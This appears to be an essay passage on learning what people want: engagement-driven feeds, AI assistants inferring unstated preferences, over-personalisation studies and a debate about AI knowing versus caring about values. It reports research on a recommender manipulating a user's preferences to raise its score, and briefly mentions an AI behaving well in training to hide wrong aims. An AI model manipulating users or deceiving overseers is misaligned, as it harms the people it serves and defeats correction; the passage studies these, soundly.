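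If the score is meant to measure what Owen wants, its weights are normative assumptions. Someone has decided that an angry reply is much better evidence that he wants to see a post than a like is.

### One user with two selves

Companies make money from people's attention, so they may not be trying to make users happy. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, argue that even a company that cared only about its users' welfare could serve them badly. They compare it to a party host whose guest has eaten nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The host may conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping someone will take it away.

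Their model divides each user into an impulsive self and a reflective self. Each video has a probability p of hooking the impulsive self, and then the user goes straight on to the next video without deciding to. Otherwise the reflective self chooses whether to stay. A video is worth v on average to the reflective self while it is still interested, and after each video it stays interested with probability q. The time spent on a video would have been worth W elsewhere. The expected number of videos in a session is

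1 ÷ (1 − q) + p ÷ (1 − p),

and the expected value of the session to the reflective self is

(v − W) ÷ (1 − q) − pW ÷ (1 − p).

In both formulas, the first term covers the videos the user wanted and the second covers the extra ones. If the total value would be negative, the reflective self doesn't open the app.

Suppose v is 2.5 and W is 1 for Owen, who watches short videos after dinner. The company tries two changes.

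| Version | q | p | Videos per session | Value to Owen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.75 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Videos that hold his interest longer | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 12 |
| Videos that are harder to stop watching | 0.75 | 0.8 | 8 | 2 |

Both changes double the length of his sessions, so a company that measured only length would think them equally successful. But the first doubles what Owen gets from a session, and the second reduces it by two-thirds. If the company kept raising p, his sessions would grow until they averaged ten videos and were worth nothing to him. With any further increase, he would stop using the app, and the company would lose one of its heaviest users after seeing steady growth.

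Kleinberg and colleagues call p "moreishness", and some of it can be worth having. If raising p from 0 to 0.5 also raised the value of each video from 2.5 to 3, the value of Owen's session would rise from 6 to 7. Sessions can also get longer for reasons other than impulse. Someone who wants to fix a tap may watch a long series of instructional videos because the app doesn't offer a good short one.

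### Telling enjoyment from lost control

The company could ask Owen how he feels after each session and compare his answers with how long he stayed. If he stays because the videos interest him, each extra video adds 1.5 to the session's value, so longer sessions are better. If he stays because the videos are hard to stop watching, the average value of a session rises until it reaches about nine videos, then falls. A session of 30 videos is worth about −2.6, so he would have done better not to start. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that in their model, if p is greater than q, satisfaction always eventually falls as sessions get longer.

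Another test is to pause the app after a few videos. Owen will carry on if he is still interested, but if he usually leaves at that point, he was probably staying on impulse. A company could also track how many people come back, because longer sessions among fewer visitors suggest that the content is hard to stop watching. Or it could turn on autoplay and see which videos people watch more. If they watch far more celebrity gossip and only slightly more science, the gossip is probably harder to stop watching.

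These tests need some theory of how a break or autoplay affects people, and they assume that people's reflective preferences are the ones that count. Kleinberg and colleagues make that assumption openly, and they need one of this kind because behaviour alone cannot settle which of Nora's actions are mistakes. The assumption seems right when Owen is still watching at one in the morning before work. It is less convincing if he thoroughly enjoys football clips but thinks he ought to watch documentaries, because that reflective preference may be snobbery.

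### The Twitter audit

Milli and colleagues tested Twitter's personalised feed in February 2023 by surveying 806 American users. Each participant installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets from their feed. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

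The researchers used the chronological feed to separate the algorithm's effect from the user's own choices, since a person who follows furious people will see furious tweets under any ranking. The table gives the differences in standard deviations, a measure of how much the answers varied in the chronological feed. By a common rule of thumb, a difference of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| Personalised feed compared with chronological feed | All tweets | Political tweets |
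|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The political tweets in the personalised feed were also more partisan and more hostile to the other side, by 0.24 each, and they made readers feel worse about their political opponents. Readers reported slightly more happiness with the personalised feed, but also more anger, sadness and anxiety. Milli and colleagues had expected it to increase happiness and reduce the other three emotions, because companies test whether their algorithms bring users back.

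Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the personalised feed. So the algorithm was showing people political tweets they wanted less while keeping them on the site longer, as the two-selves model would predict for moreish content. Across all tweets, though, people liked the personalised selection slightly more than the chronological one, so their past behaviour did contain some information about what they wanted.

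The researchers then ranked each person's 20 or so tweets by that person's own answers and kept the top ten. The resulting feeds were less angry and less partisan than the personalised ones, and made readers happier. But they became less partisan almost entirely by dropping tweets from the other side. They also contained less hostility towards the reader's own side than the personalised feeds did, but about as much towards the other side.

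People's considered answers also favoured their own political side, so asking them does not remove every bias that clicks contain. This bias is mainly a problem for other people. Owen may be content with a feed that shows him insults only about his opponents, but they also have to live with the politics that such feeds encourage. When people rated tweets equally, a modified ranking put the ones less hostile to the other side first. This greatly reduced that hostility in the feed without showing people more from their own side.

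The result may also depend on the small pool of tweets, about half of which the algorithm had picked for engagement. The pool may have contained few civil tweets from the other side. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) found less cause for worry among young adults who built their own news feeds. Their feeds had about as much content from across the political divide as a feed designed to maximise engagement. They also resembled that feed less than randomly ordered feeds did, so engagement predicted these participants' choices worse than chance.

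Neither study shows what years of using a feed do to people. Milli and colleagues cite experiments on Facebook and Instagram, lasting two weeks to three months, in which the ranking algorithm had no significant effect on how much users disliked the opposing political party.

### The case for clicks

Companies should not ignore behaviour and rely on surveys, because people may describe the person they would like to be or give the answer that sounds respectable. The young adults in the 2026 study said they wanted politically diverse perspectives, but the feeds they built were no more politically diverse than one designed for engagement. They may have overstated the wish, or had too few good posts to choose from.

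The Twitter audit asked about particular tweets, which leaves less room for this than asking about news in general. But answering the same questions about 20 tweets is tedious, and Milli and colleagues could not rule out that people grew tired of it. Surveys also produce far less data than behaviour does. Owen may rate one video a month while watching hundreds.

Clicks can reveal preferences that people wouldn't think to mention. If Owen watches videos of people restoring rusty tools several nights a week for a year, he almost certainly likes them, even if he would never list them as an interest and a survey designer would be unlikely to ask about them.

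Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using surveys to find out where behaviour can be trusted. They prove that maximising engagement gives users nearly the best possible result if none of the content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. A company could therefore rely on clicks for content about tool restoration, if longer sessions leave people more satisfied, and be more careful with political arguments. This seems better than relying on clicks alone or surveys alone for all content, though it still treats the survey answers as correct when the two disagree.

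### Telling the feed in words

Companies have recently begun to let people describe what they want. *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (Instagram, December 2025) announced a feature called Your Algorithm, which shows users an AI-generated summary of the interests Instagram has inferred and lets them type in topics they want to see more or less of. The feature began with Reels, Instagram's short videos. By June 2026 it also covered the main feed and the Explore page, and was available worldwide in English.

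Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026) describes a similar control for Threads, Meta's rival to X. A user writes a public post that begins "Dear Algo" and says what they want more or less of, and the feed adjusts for three days. Other people can repost the request to apply it to their own feeds. Three days is long enough for someone avoiding spoilers for a television programme, but someone with a lasting preference would have to repeat the public request about 120 times a year.

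Neither announcement includes data on how many people use these controls or whether they like their feeds better afterwards. Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026* describes only one reporter's experience. The reporter was surprised by how quickly the recommendations seemed to change, although Instagram labelled a skiing clip as snowboarding.

Research prototypes offer better evidence that the idea can work. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) tested feeds built from what people said they wanted. Participants who were interviewed preferred the resulting feed 48 per cent of the time and the baseline 29 per cent of the time, with no preference in the remaining cases. Other participants set out their preferences through a structured manual method. They preferred their feed 33 per cent of the time and the baseline 28 per cent, which is too close to show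 a real difference. Typing a topic into a box is probably more like the manual method. The interview may have helped people say things they would not have thought of in front of an empty box.

Choosing topics also lets people say little about how they want to spend an evening. Owen can ask for less football, but he may want football only until ten o'clock, or football without the quarrelling. If the feed still chooses among football posts by predicted engagement, asking for football could bring him more of the quarrels. Meta's *User Control* (updated in 2026) lists separate tools for some of this, including hidden words and a reminder after a set amount of time. People can also state broader preferences. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes a method that surveys people about their values and uses their answers to reorder posts from their own Twitter feeds.

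### When the feed changes the person

A feed can create interests as well as discover them, though the discussion so far has assumed that Owen's preferences exist before the feed measures them. If the feed shows him tool restoration every night, he may come to love it, and his clicks will then confirm that the feed was right.

The algorithm influenced even the chronological feed in the Twitter audit, because users tend to follow accounts it has shown them and people who post may learn to write what it promotes. Google had a similar problem when it learned routes from drivers who were following its directions, but a feed may also change what people want.

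*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this with a model in which a person's reward function can change, including through the machine's actions. In its main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He hates them at first, so the first one scores −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each one after that scores +100. The total is zero after two steps and positive from the third. A system that maximizes the sum of Bob's reactions as they happen will therefore convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead, even though he never wanted it to.

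A recommender system can learn to change Bob's tastes without anyone intending it. His tastes affect its score, and changing them is sometimes the easiest way to raise it. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems have this incentive when they are trained by reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over time.

Planning less far ahead removes some of these incentives but creates others. A system that optimizes only for the next click will favor clickbait, because its objective leaves out the later loss of users' trust. YouTube explored planning further ahead partly to avoid this. No planning length is safe in every case, because some kinds of influence increase engagement immediately and others only after months.

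Changing people's preferences is not always bad, either. Suppose Owen finds opera dull, but comes to love it because a feed keeps playing it to him. His numbers could be exactly the same as Bob's, but many people would call the change an education. Someone therefore has to decide which influences are legitimate, because that can't be worked out from the numbers.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of whose preferences a system should satisfy when a person changes.

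| Preferences that count | Cost |
|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | The system may gain by making the person easier to please |
| Those the person has at the end | Manipulation counts as success if the person ends up approving of it |
| Those the person had at the start | The person may be unable to change their mind |
| Those the person would have had at each moment without the system | The system cannot help the person develop better preferences, and may still influence them badly |
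| Those of each moment, provided the system leaves their natural course unchanged | The system may be able to do almost nothing |
| Those of the present moment, with no planning ahead | The system is less capable, and clickbait still pays |
| One set chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it, and pursuing it may still change the person |
| All those the person could come to have, so that each must find the system at least as good as inaction | Often only inaction qualifies |

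Keeping to someone's original preferences can fail, even though it seems the safest option. In the paper's example, Derek longs to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. Once he becomes one, he hates it. A system that still served his original ambition would push him into poetry and then keep him there, however miserable he was. Under the same approach, Owen's feed might keep following the preferences he had when he opened his account.

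The last answer in the table, the researchers' own proposal, allows influence that every version of the person would accept. This might include teaching Owen to repair the tools he watches other people repair. The proposal would not help Bob, because one version of him objects to exactly what the other wants.

The examples are deliberately simple and assume that the system has full information about what each version of the person wants and how its actions would change him. Real feeds have much less information, which makes the choice harder. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose wishes change, even without a general theory of how to do it. A friend might remind Owen that he meant to stop at ten, but probably wouldn't hide his phone unless he had asked.

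Owen could also ask a machine for the stronger kind of help. In another of the paper's examples, Alice tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, and later tells it to forget that and order her a takeaway. If the assistant obeys the second instruction, the first was useless, but if it refuses, it overrules what Alice wants now. Meta's time reminder avoids this dilemma by leaving the decision to the person holding the phone, though at one in the morning Owen may be acting on impulse.

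## What users leave unsaid to AI assistants

Assistants built on language models can book hotels and buy things, so a preference the user leaves out can cost money. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) describes a traveller who tells an AI to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington, D.C. The AI may pick a ticket with an extremely long layover, which the traveller would have wanted to avoid but didn't rule out, and the ticket may be non-refundable.

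Suppose Helen is booking a flight to Washington. The cheapest ticket costs $1,400 and has a 19-hour layover in Singapore, while a $1,520 ticket has a three-hour layover. She could have asked the assistant to avoid long layovers, but she would also have had to specify how long is too long and how much she would pay to avoid one. The assistant might be able to infer this from her past bookings. If she once paid $90 more to save five hours, an hour was worth at least $18 to her. If she once refused to pay $200 more to save four hours, an hour was worth no more than $50. The more expensive ticket to Washington saves 16 hours for $120, or $7.50 an hour, so she would probably want it. She would probably not pay another $120 to save two more hours. This assumes that she paid for the earlier tickets herself and that her time is worth about the same on every trip.

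### Choices and written instructions

Ellis and Huang compared these two kinds of evidence in an experiment with 267 American adults between February and April 2026. Each person made 13 choices between two lotteries, such as a guaranteed prize and a good chance of a larger one. They then wrote instructions for an AI that would choose for them in similar lotteries, with their own choices still available on screen. They had to spend at least a minute on the instructions, and their bonus could depend on what the AI chose. Finally, they made 13 new choices themselves. The researchers tested how many of these new choices the language model Claude Opus 4.5 could predict when given different information.

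| Information given to Claude | Later choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| Two easy choices | 68% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from the person's 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

Most of the accuracy came from knowing how people in general choose. Each person's 13 choices added nine percentage points, and the instructions added six. A standard economic model of attitudes to risk, fitted to the same choices, reached 75 per cent accuracy, so Claude used the choices about as well as the usual method does.

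Two choices from the harder problems were enough to match the instructions. Choices from problems where one lottery was plainly better helped less, presumably because nearly everyone answers those the same way.

People's instructions left out information that can be put into writing. The instructions Claude wrote were over six times as long and mentioned "expected value" more often, while people wrote about the "highest" prize or the "chance" of winning. The main results were similar when the researchers used GPT-5.4 instead of Claude, although the instructions GPT-5.4 wrote did no better than people's own.

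Predictions from instructions were least accurate for people whose choices broke a standard rule of rational choice. Someone breaks this rule if she prefers a guaranteed prize to an 80 per cent chance of a larger one, but prefers a 20 per cent chance of the larger prize to a 25 per cent chance of the smaller. The second pair simply cuts each chance of winning to a quarter, so under the rule she should choose the same way both times. The first 13 problems gave people four opportunities to be inconsistent in this way. Each inconsistency was associated with a fall of 4.1 points in the accuracy of predictions from instructions, and 2.6 points in the accuracy of predictions from choices.

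Ellis and Huang suggest that these people may have more complicated preferences, which are harder to describe. But some of the choices may be mistakes, and a prediction counts as correct if it matches what the person later does. If someone writes down what she would choose on reflection and then chooses something else, a prediction based on her instructions counts as wrong. The test therefore cannot show which source better reflects what people would want after thinking it over.

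Individual results also varied widely around the average. Choices worked better for 46 per cent of people and instructions for 28 per cent, and the two tied for the rest. When people had to choose which kind of information an AI should use on their behalf, they could not reliably pick the one that worked better for them. Excluding ties, 56 per cent picked correctly, which is not significantly more than the 50 per cent expected by chance.

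An assistant could use both a person's written instructions and their past choices, but the two predicted different choices about a quarter of the time. In those cases, Claude followed the written instructions 67 per cent of the time and GPT-5.4 49 per cent. Helen's assistant might therefore weigh her words against her past bookings differently depending on which company made it. How much weight to give each is another normative assumption, and Helen would probably never know that the company had made it for her.

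Lotteries are a limited guide to how people like to live. A lottery has only prizes and chances, and the experiment displayed all of them, along with averages and other summaries. Nobody has a similar list of everything that makes an evening at home pleasant. The new lotteries also closely resembled the old ones, whereas 13 decisions about Ruth's heating would reveal little about how she likes her kitchen. People probably find it harder to describe how they like to live than which lotteries they prefer, which favours learning from their choices. But the options in real choices differ in many respects at once, so each choice is also harder to interpret. Ellis and Huang leave more complicated choices to future research.

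### What everyone expects

Users leave some requirements unsaid because anyone would expect them. In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter tested whether assistants could work out such requirements. Their benchmark, published by the data company Labelbox in February 2026, has 205 scenarios set on a simulated iPhone. Each starts with a simple request, and the assistant can find out what else matters by looking around the phone.

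In one scenario, a user wants to connect a colleague's AirPods so they can listen to a podcast with one earbud each. With stereo sound, each person would hear only one channel, and because the phone's balance is set well to the right, whoever has the left earbud would hear very little. Besides connecting the AirPods, the assistant has to switch to mono, centre the balance, and restart the podcast, which pauses when the sound switches to mono. In one published run, a model does all of this in eight steps.

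To pass a scenario, an assistant had to meet every requirement on its checklist. The best of the 16 models, GPT-5.2-pro, passed 48.3 per cent of scenarios, and the weakest, the small model Gemma 3n, passed 4.9 per cent. On average, GPT-5.2-pro met 72.7 per cent of a scenario's requirements. Newer models did not always do better. GPT-5 passed 44.9 per cent of scenarios, while its successor, GPT-5.1, passed 20.5 per cent. The scores date from February 2026, and companies have released newer models since.

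The figure of 48.3 per cent comes from scenarios that a program made harder until the model attempting them failed or the program ran out of attempts. The researchers then discarded any scenario that all the leading models passed or that none of them passed. The remaining scenarios are useful for comparing models, but they aren't a sample of what people ask their phones to do, so the figure doesn't mean that assistants fail half of everyday requests.

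In 156 runs that met only some requirements, the models often acted without looking for relevant information, such as a clash in the calendar. They also changed settings without checking whether the change should be temporary. Similarly, an assistant can pass the AirPods checklist without moving the balance back afterwards, though a user who had moved it because of poor hearing in the right ear would want it restored.

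Sirdeshmukh and Wetter did not let the models ask questions. They reasoned that people often don't want an automated assistant to interrupt them, and they regard knowing when to ask as a separate skill. For some requests, that skill is clearly more useful than guessing what the user wants. An assistant that has to delete old documents to free up space could spend a long time guessing which ones matter, when it could find out with a single question.

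The benchmark also deliberately leaves out personal tastes. Two experts checked that each scenario's requirements reflected shared expectations and not the author's peculiarities. Ruth's preference for an open bedroom window would not have passed that check. A model could get a perfect score by predicting only what most people would want, much as Victor Smith based his diet on foods that 90 per cent of families ate.

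### Preferences that appear during a conversation

Finding out what a person wants usually takes a conversation. UserBench, a 2025 travel-planning benchmark, tests whether an assistant can draw out preferences a simulated user has not mentioned. *ACCORD*, published in August 2026, builds on it by adding preferences that change or appear during the conversation. It has 100 shopping tasks and 100 travel tasks, with another language model playing the user.

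One simulated shopper wants protein powder. She needs it to be free of dairy and gluten, but doesn't say so at first. She would prefer it without genetically modified ingredients, but would accept a powder that contains them. She asks for strawberry, which is unavailable, and will settle for vanilla if the assistant tells her strawberry is out. She also wants a tub with 19 servings, but says so only if the assistant mentions that size.

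The table gives average scores for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest of the five models tested. A score of 1 means the model fully satisfied every preference of that kind.

| Kind of preference | Shopping | Travel |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, but not mentioned at first | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Flexible | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Impossible, with an acceptable substitute | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| Appears only when the assistant mentions something | 0.23 | 0.65 |

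The scores for flexible preferences are high partly because an assistant gets some credit even when it misses a preference. Claude satisfied every preference in only 26 per cent of shopping tasks and 21 per cent of travel tasks. With different instructions it reached 29 per cent in shopping, the best result for any model. The benchmark dates from August 2026 but tested models from 2025 or earlier, so these figures too may understate what current assistants can do.

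*ACCORD* describes preferences that appear during the conversation as the hardest kind for every model in both settings. That is true of shopping, but in travel Claude and two other models did slightly better on them than on impossible ones. This may be because each travel search has about 14 options, one of which satisfies everything, so an assistant that finds it for other reasons also satisfies preferences it never learned about. This is much less likely in a shop with more than a million products.

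The assistants asked few questions. The travel tasks had about 11 preferences each, but GPT-5.1 sent its user an average of two messages. When the researchers told the models to consider before every step whether they were unsure what the user wanted, Claude sent more messages in the travel tasks, 7.5 on average instead of 4.5, but didn't get more trips entirely right. An older model, Llama 3.1, used up its turns asking questions and completed only 22.5 per cent of travel tasks, down from 95.7 per cent. Asking more therefore helps only if the questions are about things that would change the booking, as in the assistance games that Russell and his colleagues study.

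Helen might discover a preference in the same way. She told her assistant to buy the cheapest ticket, but if it mentions that the 19-hour layover is in Singapore, she may remember a friend who lives there and decide she would enjoy a day in the city. A general question about layovers would not have revealed this, and her past bookings would have suggested the opposite.

The simulated users make such discoveries look simpler than they are. Their instructions list every preference in advance, including the ones that supposedly form during the conversation. In one travel task, the user refuses to fly with three particular airlines but mentions this only when one of them comes up. A real traveller who felt that strongly would have known it before the conversation, so the preference is unstated rather than unformed.

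A preference that actually forms during the conversation depends on what the assistant chooses to show. *ACCORD* gives the example of someone shopping for running shoes who first hears of carbon-fibre plates from the assistant and then realises she wants them. The assistant may have taught her something useful about shoes or talked her into spending more, and the benchmark score is the same either way. Bob's and Owen's feeds raised the same problem, but an assistant can shape a preference in one conversation.

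### Reading too much into a preference

*Aligning Deep Implicit Preferences by Learning to Reason Defensively* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who says she is not comfortable sharing her real-time location and asks how to keep her family updated. An assistant might suggest a service that sends them her location when she arrives. The researchers consider this a failure because it follows her words but misses a deeper wish for privacy and for control over what she tells people about her life.

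They may be right about her, or she may only dislike the idea of someone watching her move across a map and be glad to have an automatic message sent when she arrives. Her sentence fits both explanations, just as Joan's commute fitted more than one value of her time.

Li and colleagues created 3,000 scenarios to teach models to infer the preferences behind such statements, and had language models supply and criticise the reasoning. They then trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the results. On new scenarios of the same kind, its success at following preferences rose from 23 to 85 per cent, though training it to imitate good examples achieved 83 per cent. On a separate test of stated preferences, its success rose from 37.5 to 68.8 per cent, but the model had scored 62.5 per cent before training when told to reason step by step. The much larger gain on the researchers' own scenarios suggests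 that the model partly learned what their evaluators look for. Because the scenarios were invented, the researchers could not ask real users whether they held the deeper preferences.

These mistakes matter more when an assistant remembers them. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* that the preferences people state are often informative but sparse, so developers frequently rely on ones they infer from behaviour. An assistant that stores either kind has to decide which ones apply to each new request. Suppose Joan's assistant has correctly learned that she likes driving by the river. Her sister has a fall, and Joan asks for directions to the hospital. If the assistant sends her by the river, it has applied a real preference where it doesn't belong.

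Researchers call this over-personalisation. In *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (September 2026), Jang, Jun and Lee investigated why it happens. They gave models a list of a user's preferences and a request to which only some of them applied. When they asked the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 only to decide which preferences applied, it correctly rejected 99 per cent of the unsuitable ones on one test. When they asked it to write the reply, it used them anyway. Its replies scored 9.44 on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 means unsuitable preferences appear throughout.

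Information about which preferences were suitable might have been lost while the model was writing. Jang and colleagues tested this by training simple classifiers on the models' internal activity, and found that the information was still there. They then asked models to decide which preferences applied before writing the reply, all in a single response. Ministral 3 8B, a smaller model, had rejected 84 per cent of the unsuitable preferences when it only had to decide, but rejected 19 per cent when it also had to write a reply. In most cases where a model used an unsuitable preference, it had first wrongly decided that the preference applied.

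The researchers measured how strongly a model leaned towards using a preference by the score

s = ln P(apply) − ln P(suppress),

where each P is the probability the model gives to that decision. On one test, telling Ministral 3 8B that it would also have to write a reply raised its average score by about 3. A preference that scored −2 beforehand, which corresponds to a 12 per cent chance that the model would apply it, would then score 1, or 73 per cent. Telling the model to write the fixed phrase "Task completed." instead made almost no difference, so the cause was the task of writing a reply and not merely having a second task.

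The model could still tell suitable preferences from unsuitable ones about as well as before, and tended to score the suitable ones higher, but all its scores had shifted towards "apply". The researchers therefore subtracted the average shift from every score before the model decided. On the same test, this raised the share of unsuitable preferences that Ministral 3 8B rejected from 15 to 71 per cent. The replies did not always improve as much. On a second test, the scores for unsuitable content fell by only 0.3 to 0.4 points for three of the four models and did not change for Gemma.

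Asking for the decision in a separate request often worked better. When the researchers included Gemma's own earlier decisions in the request for a reply, its score for unsuitable content fell from 9.4 to 1.1 on the first test and from 8.3 to 5.2 on the second. Joan's assistant might also do better if it decided whether her love of the river mattered that evening before it planned the route. But the models in the study had between 8 and 31 billion parameters, so the largest commercial assistants may behave differently.

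### Knowing what people value and acting on it

Language models evidently know a lot about what people ordinarily want. Most could explain why Helen might dislike spending 19 hours in an airport. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) argued that this should change people's minds about how hard AI alignment is. He addressed researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), particularly Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger.

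Barnett distinguishes three things an AI might do: understand human values, in the sense that the information is somewhere inside it; give a usable account of them, so that people can ask how good or bad an outcome would be and get a reliable answer; and care about them, so that they determine what it does. He thinks MIRI expected a usable account to be hard to obtain, and that GPT-4 came close to supplying one, with judgement approaching that of an average person. He agrees that MIRI never expected advanced AI to lack understanding, and he does not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values.

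Barnett's evidence includes "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes", in which a device misunderstands a man's wish to rescue his mother. According to the essay, the difficulty is describing all the judgements the man would make, which Barnett takes to mean ordinary human judgements rather than those of an ideal moral thinker. He also cites a 2017 talk by Soares about Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom, which floods the room because its instructions were only to fill a cauldron. Soares called this a fairly realistic depiction of AI and said the first difficulty was everything Mickey's instructions had left out. GPT-4 would not make that mistake if asked how full a cauldron should be.

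Yudkowsky replied that he had always expected a superintelligent AI to predict human judgements easily. He thinks the complexity of human values matters because the AI's goals have to include all of it, and that predicting those values accurately does not ensure this. A fraudster, for example, may understand his victim's hopes better than her friends do without caring whether they are fulfilled.

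Those who defend this view add that training tends to correct an AI's false beliefs about people because they lead to bad predictions, whereas having the wrong aims need not make its predictions worse. Critics answer that training can also penalise bad behaviour, and that developers control what it rewards. The defenders reply that an AI with the wrong aims might behave well during training in order to further them, in which case its good behaviour would reveal little about its aims.

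They also disagree about how much it helps to be able to ask a model what is good. A programmer could already have built a system that phoned a stranger to ask, and nobody would have thought that solved the problem. But a stranger is slow and knows little about the situation, whereas a language model can be part of the system that makes the decision. The question is then whether the rest of the system will follow the model's answer.

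Barnett seems largely right on the narrower historical point. The broom and the burning building are hard to read as stories only about an AI that understands its instructions but doesn't care. Bensinger has acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky did not expect AI to handle language this well so early. But even if it is easier than expected to make an AI understand instructions, that does not show that it is easy to make it care about them. Barnett also thinks the current arguments matter more than who was right ten years ago.

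The over-personalisation study is the most directly relevant here because it measured knowing and acting separately. Gemma could say which preferences were unsuitable and then write a reply full of them. Anyone who tested its judgement only by asking questions would have badly misjudged how it would behave. That supports Yudkowsky's distinction, but it is weak evidence for his larger worry, because nothing in the study suggests that Gemma had aims of its own, and the researchers could largely correct its decisions by subtracting a number. The separate request is also a small example of what Barnett had in mind, since it uses the model's stated judgement to guide what the model does. It worked very well on one test and only partly on the other.

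The phone benchmark is harder to interpret because it scores only what the models did. It shows that in early 2026 models often failed to meet expectations that most people share, which counts against the stronger part of Barnett's claim, that GPT-4 already carried out what users intended. But a model that left the podcast in stereo may have been able to predict that both listeners would want to hear all of it, and failed because it never checked the setting.

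The lottery experiment and the simulated shoppers concern preferences that differ from one person to the next. Barnett's standard, the judgement of an average person, is enough to tell that a man wants his mother rescued alive, but it helps less with these preferences. Claude predicted 65 per cent of lottery choices without any information about the people making them, and it needed their own choices or words to do better. If Ruth asked about an open bedroom window in January, a model with information only about what most people want would probably advise her to close it.

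## What people want to go on doing themselves

An assistant could work out every result its owner wants and still spoil her day by producing them all itself. A process preference concerns how something is done or who does it, as well as the result. Underhill, in Williamson's story, wanted a screen door that didn't sag, but he was whistling because he had mended it himself. Several groups of researchers have asked people directly which activities they would hand over to a machine and which they would keep.

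### Bathrooms and birthday presents

To choose household activities for testing robots, *BEHAVIOR-1K* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) asked people what they would like robots to do. The activities came from time-use surveys and from WikiHow, a website of instructions. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, 1,461 people in the United States rated activities from 1 to 10 for "how much you want a robot to do this activity for you". Each of the 2,090 activities received 50 ratings. Average scores ranged from 1.9 to 9.3, with an overall mean of 5.16.

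| Most wanted, highest first | Least wanted, lowest first |
|---|---|
| Wash floor | Opening presents |
| Clean bathrooms | Play squash |
| Clean after a wild party | Buy a ring |
| Clean floors | Mix baby cereal |
| Mop floors | Throw darts |
| Clean a shower | Balayage (painting highlights into hair) |
| Clean toilet | Play snooker |
| Clean bathtub | Open Christmas presents |

Some of the low scores are unsurprising. If a robot plays squash for someone, that person doesn't get to play. Mixing baby cereal also scored low, even though it produces something useful. Parents may enjoy feeding their babies, or they may not trust a robot with a baby's food. A more reliable robot would remove the second objection but not the first. Respondents gave only ratings, so the scores can't show how much each reason mattered.

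Like the pooled driving data, the averages hide disagreement. The list had more than 200 cooking activities, and the researchers report that people wanted help with cooking large feasts. That doesn't tell us whether a particular cook wants a robot in her kitchen.

Before the survey, Li and colleagues removed activities their simulator could not handle, including reading a book and anything that involved other people or live animals. The removed activities probably included many of the things people would least like to give up.

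### Tasks at work

Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, asked a similar question about jobs. Between January and May 2025, they surveyed 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations about 844 tasks that can be done on a computer. Workers rated only tasks they knew. They first considered how much they enjoyed each task and whether they feared losing their job, then rated how much they would want an AI system to do the task for them if it could do it completely, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("entirely").

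For 46.1 per cent of tasks, the average rating was above 3, which the researchers count as a positive attitude to automation. Only 6.2 per cent of tasks averaged 2 or below. When workers gave a rating of 3 or more, the most common reason was to free up time for high-value work, which they chose in 69 per cent of cases. In 47 per cent they said the task was repetitive, in another 47 per cent that automation could improve quality, and in 26 per cent that the task was stressful. (They could give more than one reason.)

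Shao and colleagues looked for reasons against automation in workers' spoken answers about how they imagined using AI. About 28 per cent of workers expressed fear or another negative feeling. Of these, 45 per cent doubted that AI was accurate or reliable, 23 per cent feared for their jobs, and 16 per cent said it lacked human qualities, a category that included worries about losing creative control. In arts, design and media, workers' average rating of automation was positive for only 17 per cent of tasks. One worker in that field wanted AI to make the workflow less tedious, but added, "No content creation".

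Across all tasks, people tended to be less keen to automate the ones they enjoyed more, but enjoyment alone was a poor predictor. Its correlation with the wish for automation was −0.28, where 0 means no relation and −1 means that the wish for automation always falls as enjoyment rises. Asking people to think about enjoyment just before they gave their ratings may have strengthened the link.

The researchers also report that workers generally want more human involvement than AI experts consider necessary. This is weaker evidence of how people like to work than it appears, because the question was how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively". An editor who answers "essential" may love editing or think AI edits badly.

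Newer surveys ask about enjoyment more directly. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI. It covered 45 tasks from work and everyday life, grouped into nine areas such as travel, personal finance and mental health, and each person judged one randomly chosen task from each area. People who worried that automating a task would make their life less exciting or fulfilling wanted less of it automated, even after the researchers allowed for trust, expected savings and other factors. Respondents were more willing to hand over communication and travel tasks than health tasks.

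People who wanted at least some automation also described how the AI should work. In 66 per cent of usable answers they wanted it to help or work alongside them, and in 48 per cent they wanted it to do the task itself. Some answers asked for both. The researchers conclude that people often want to keep some involvement or authority. That seems right about involvement, but only 9 per cent of the answers explicitly reserved a right to review or overrule what the AI did.

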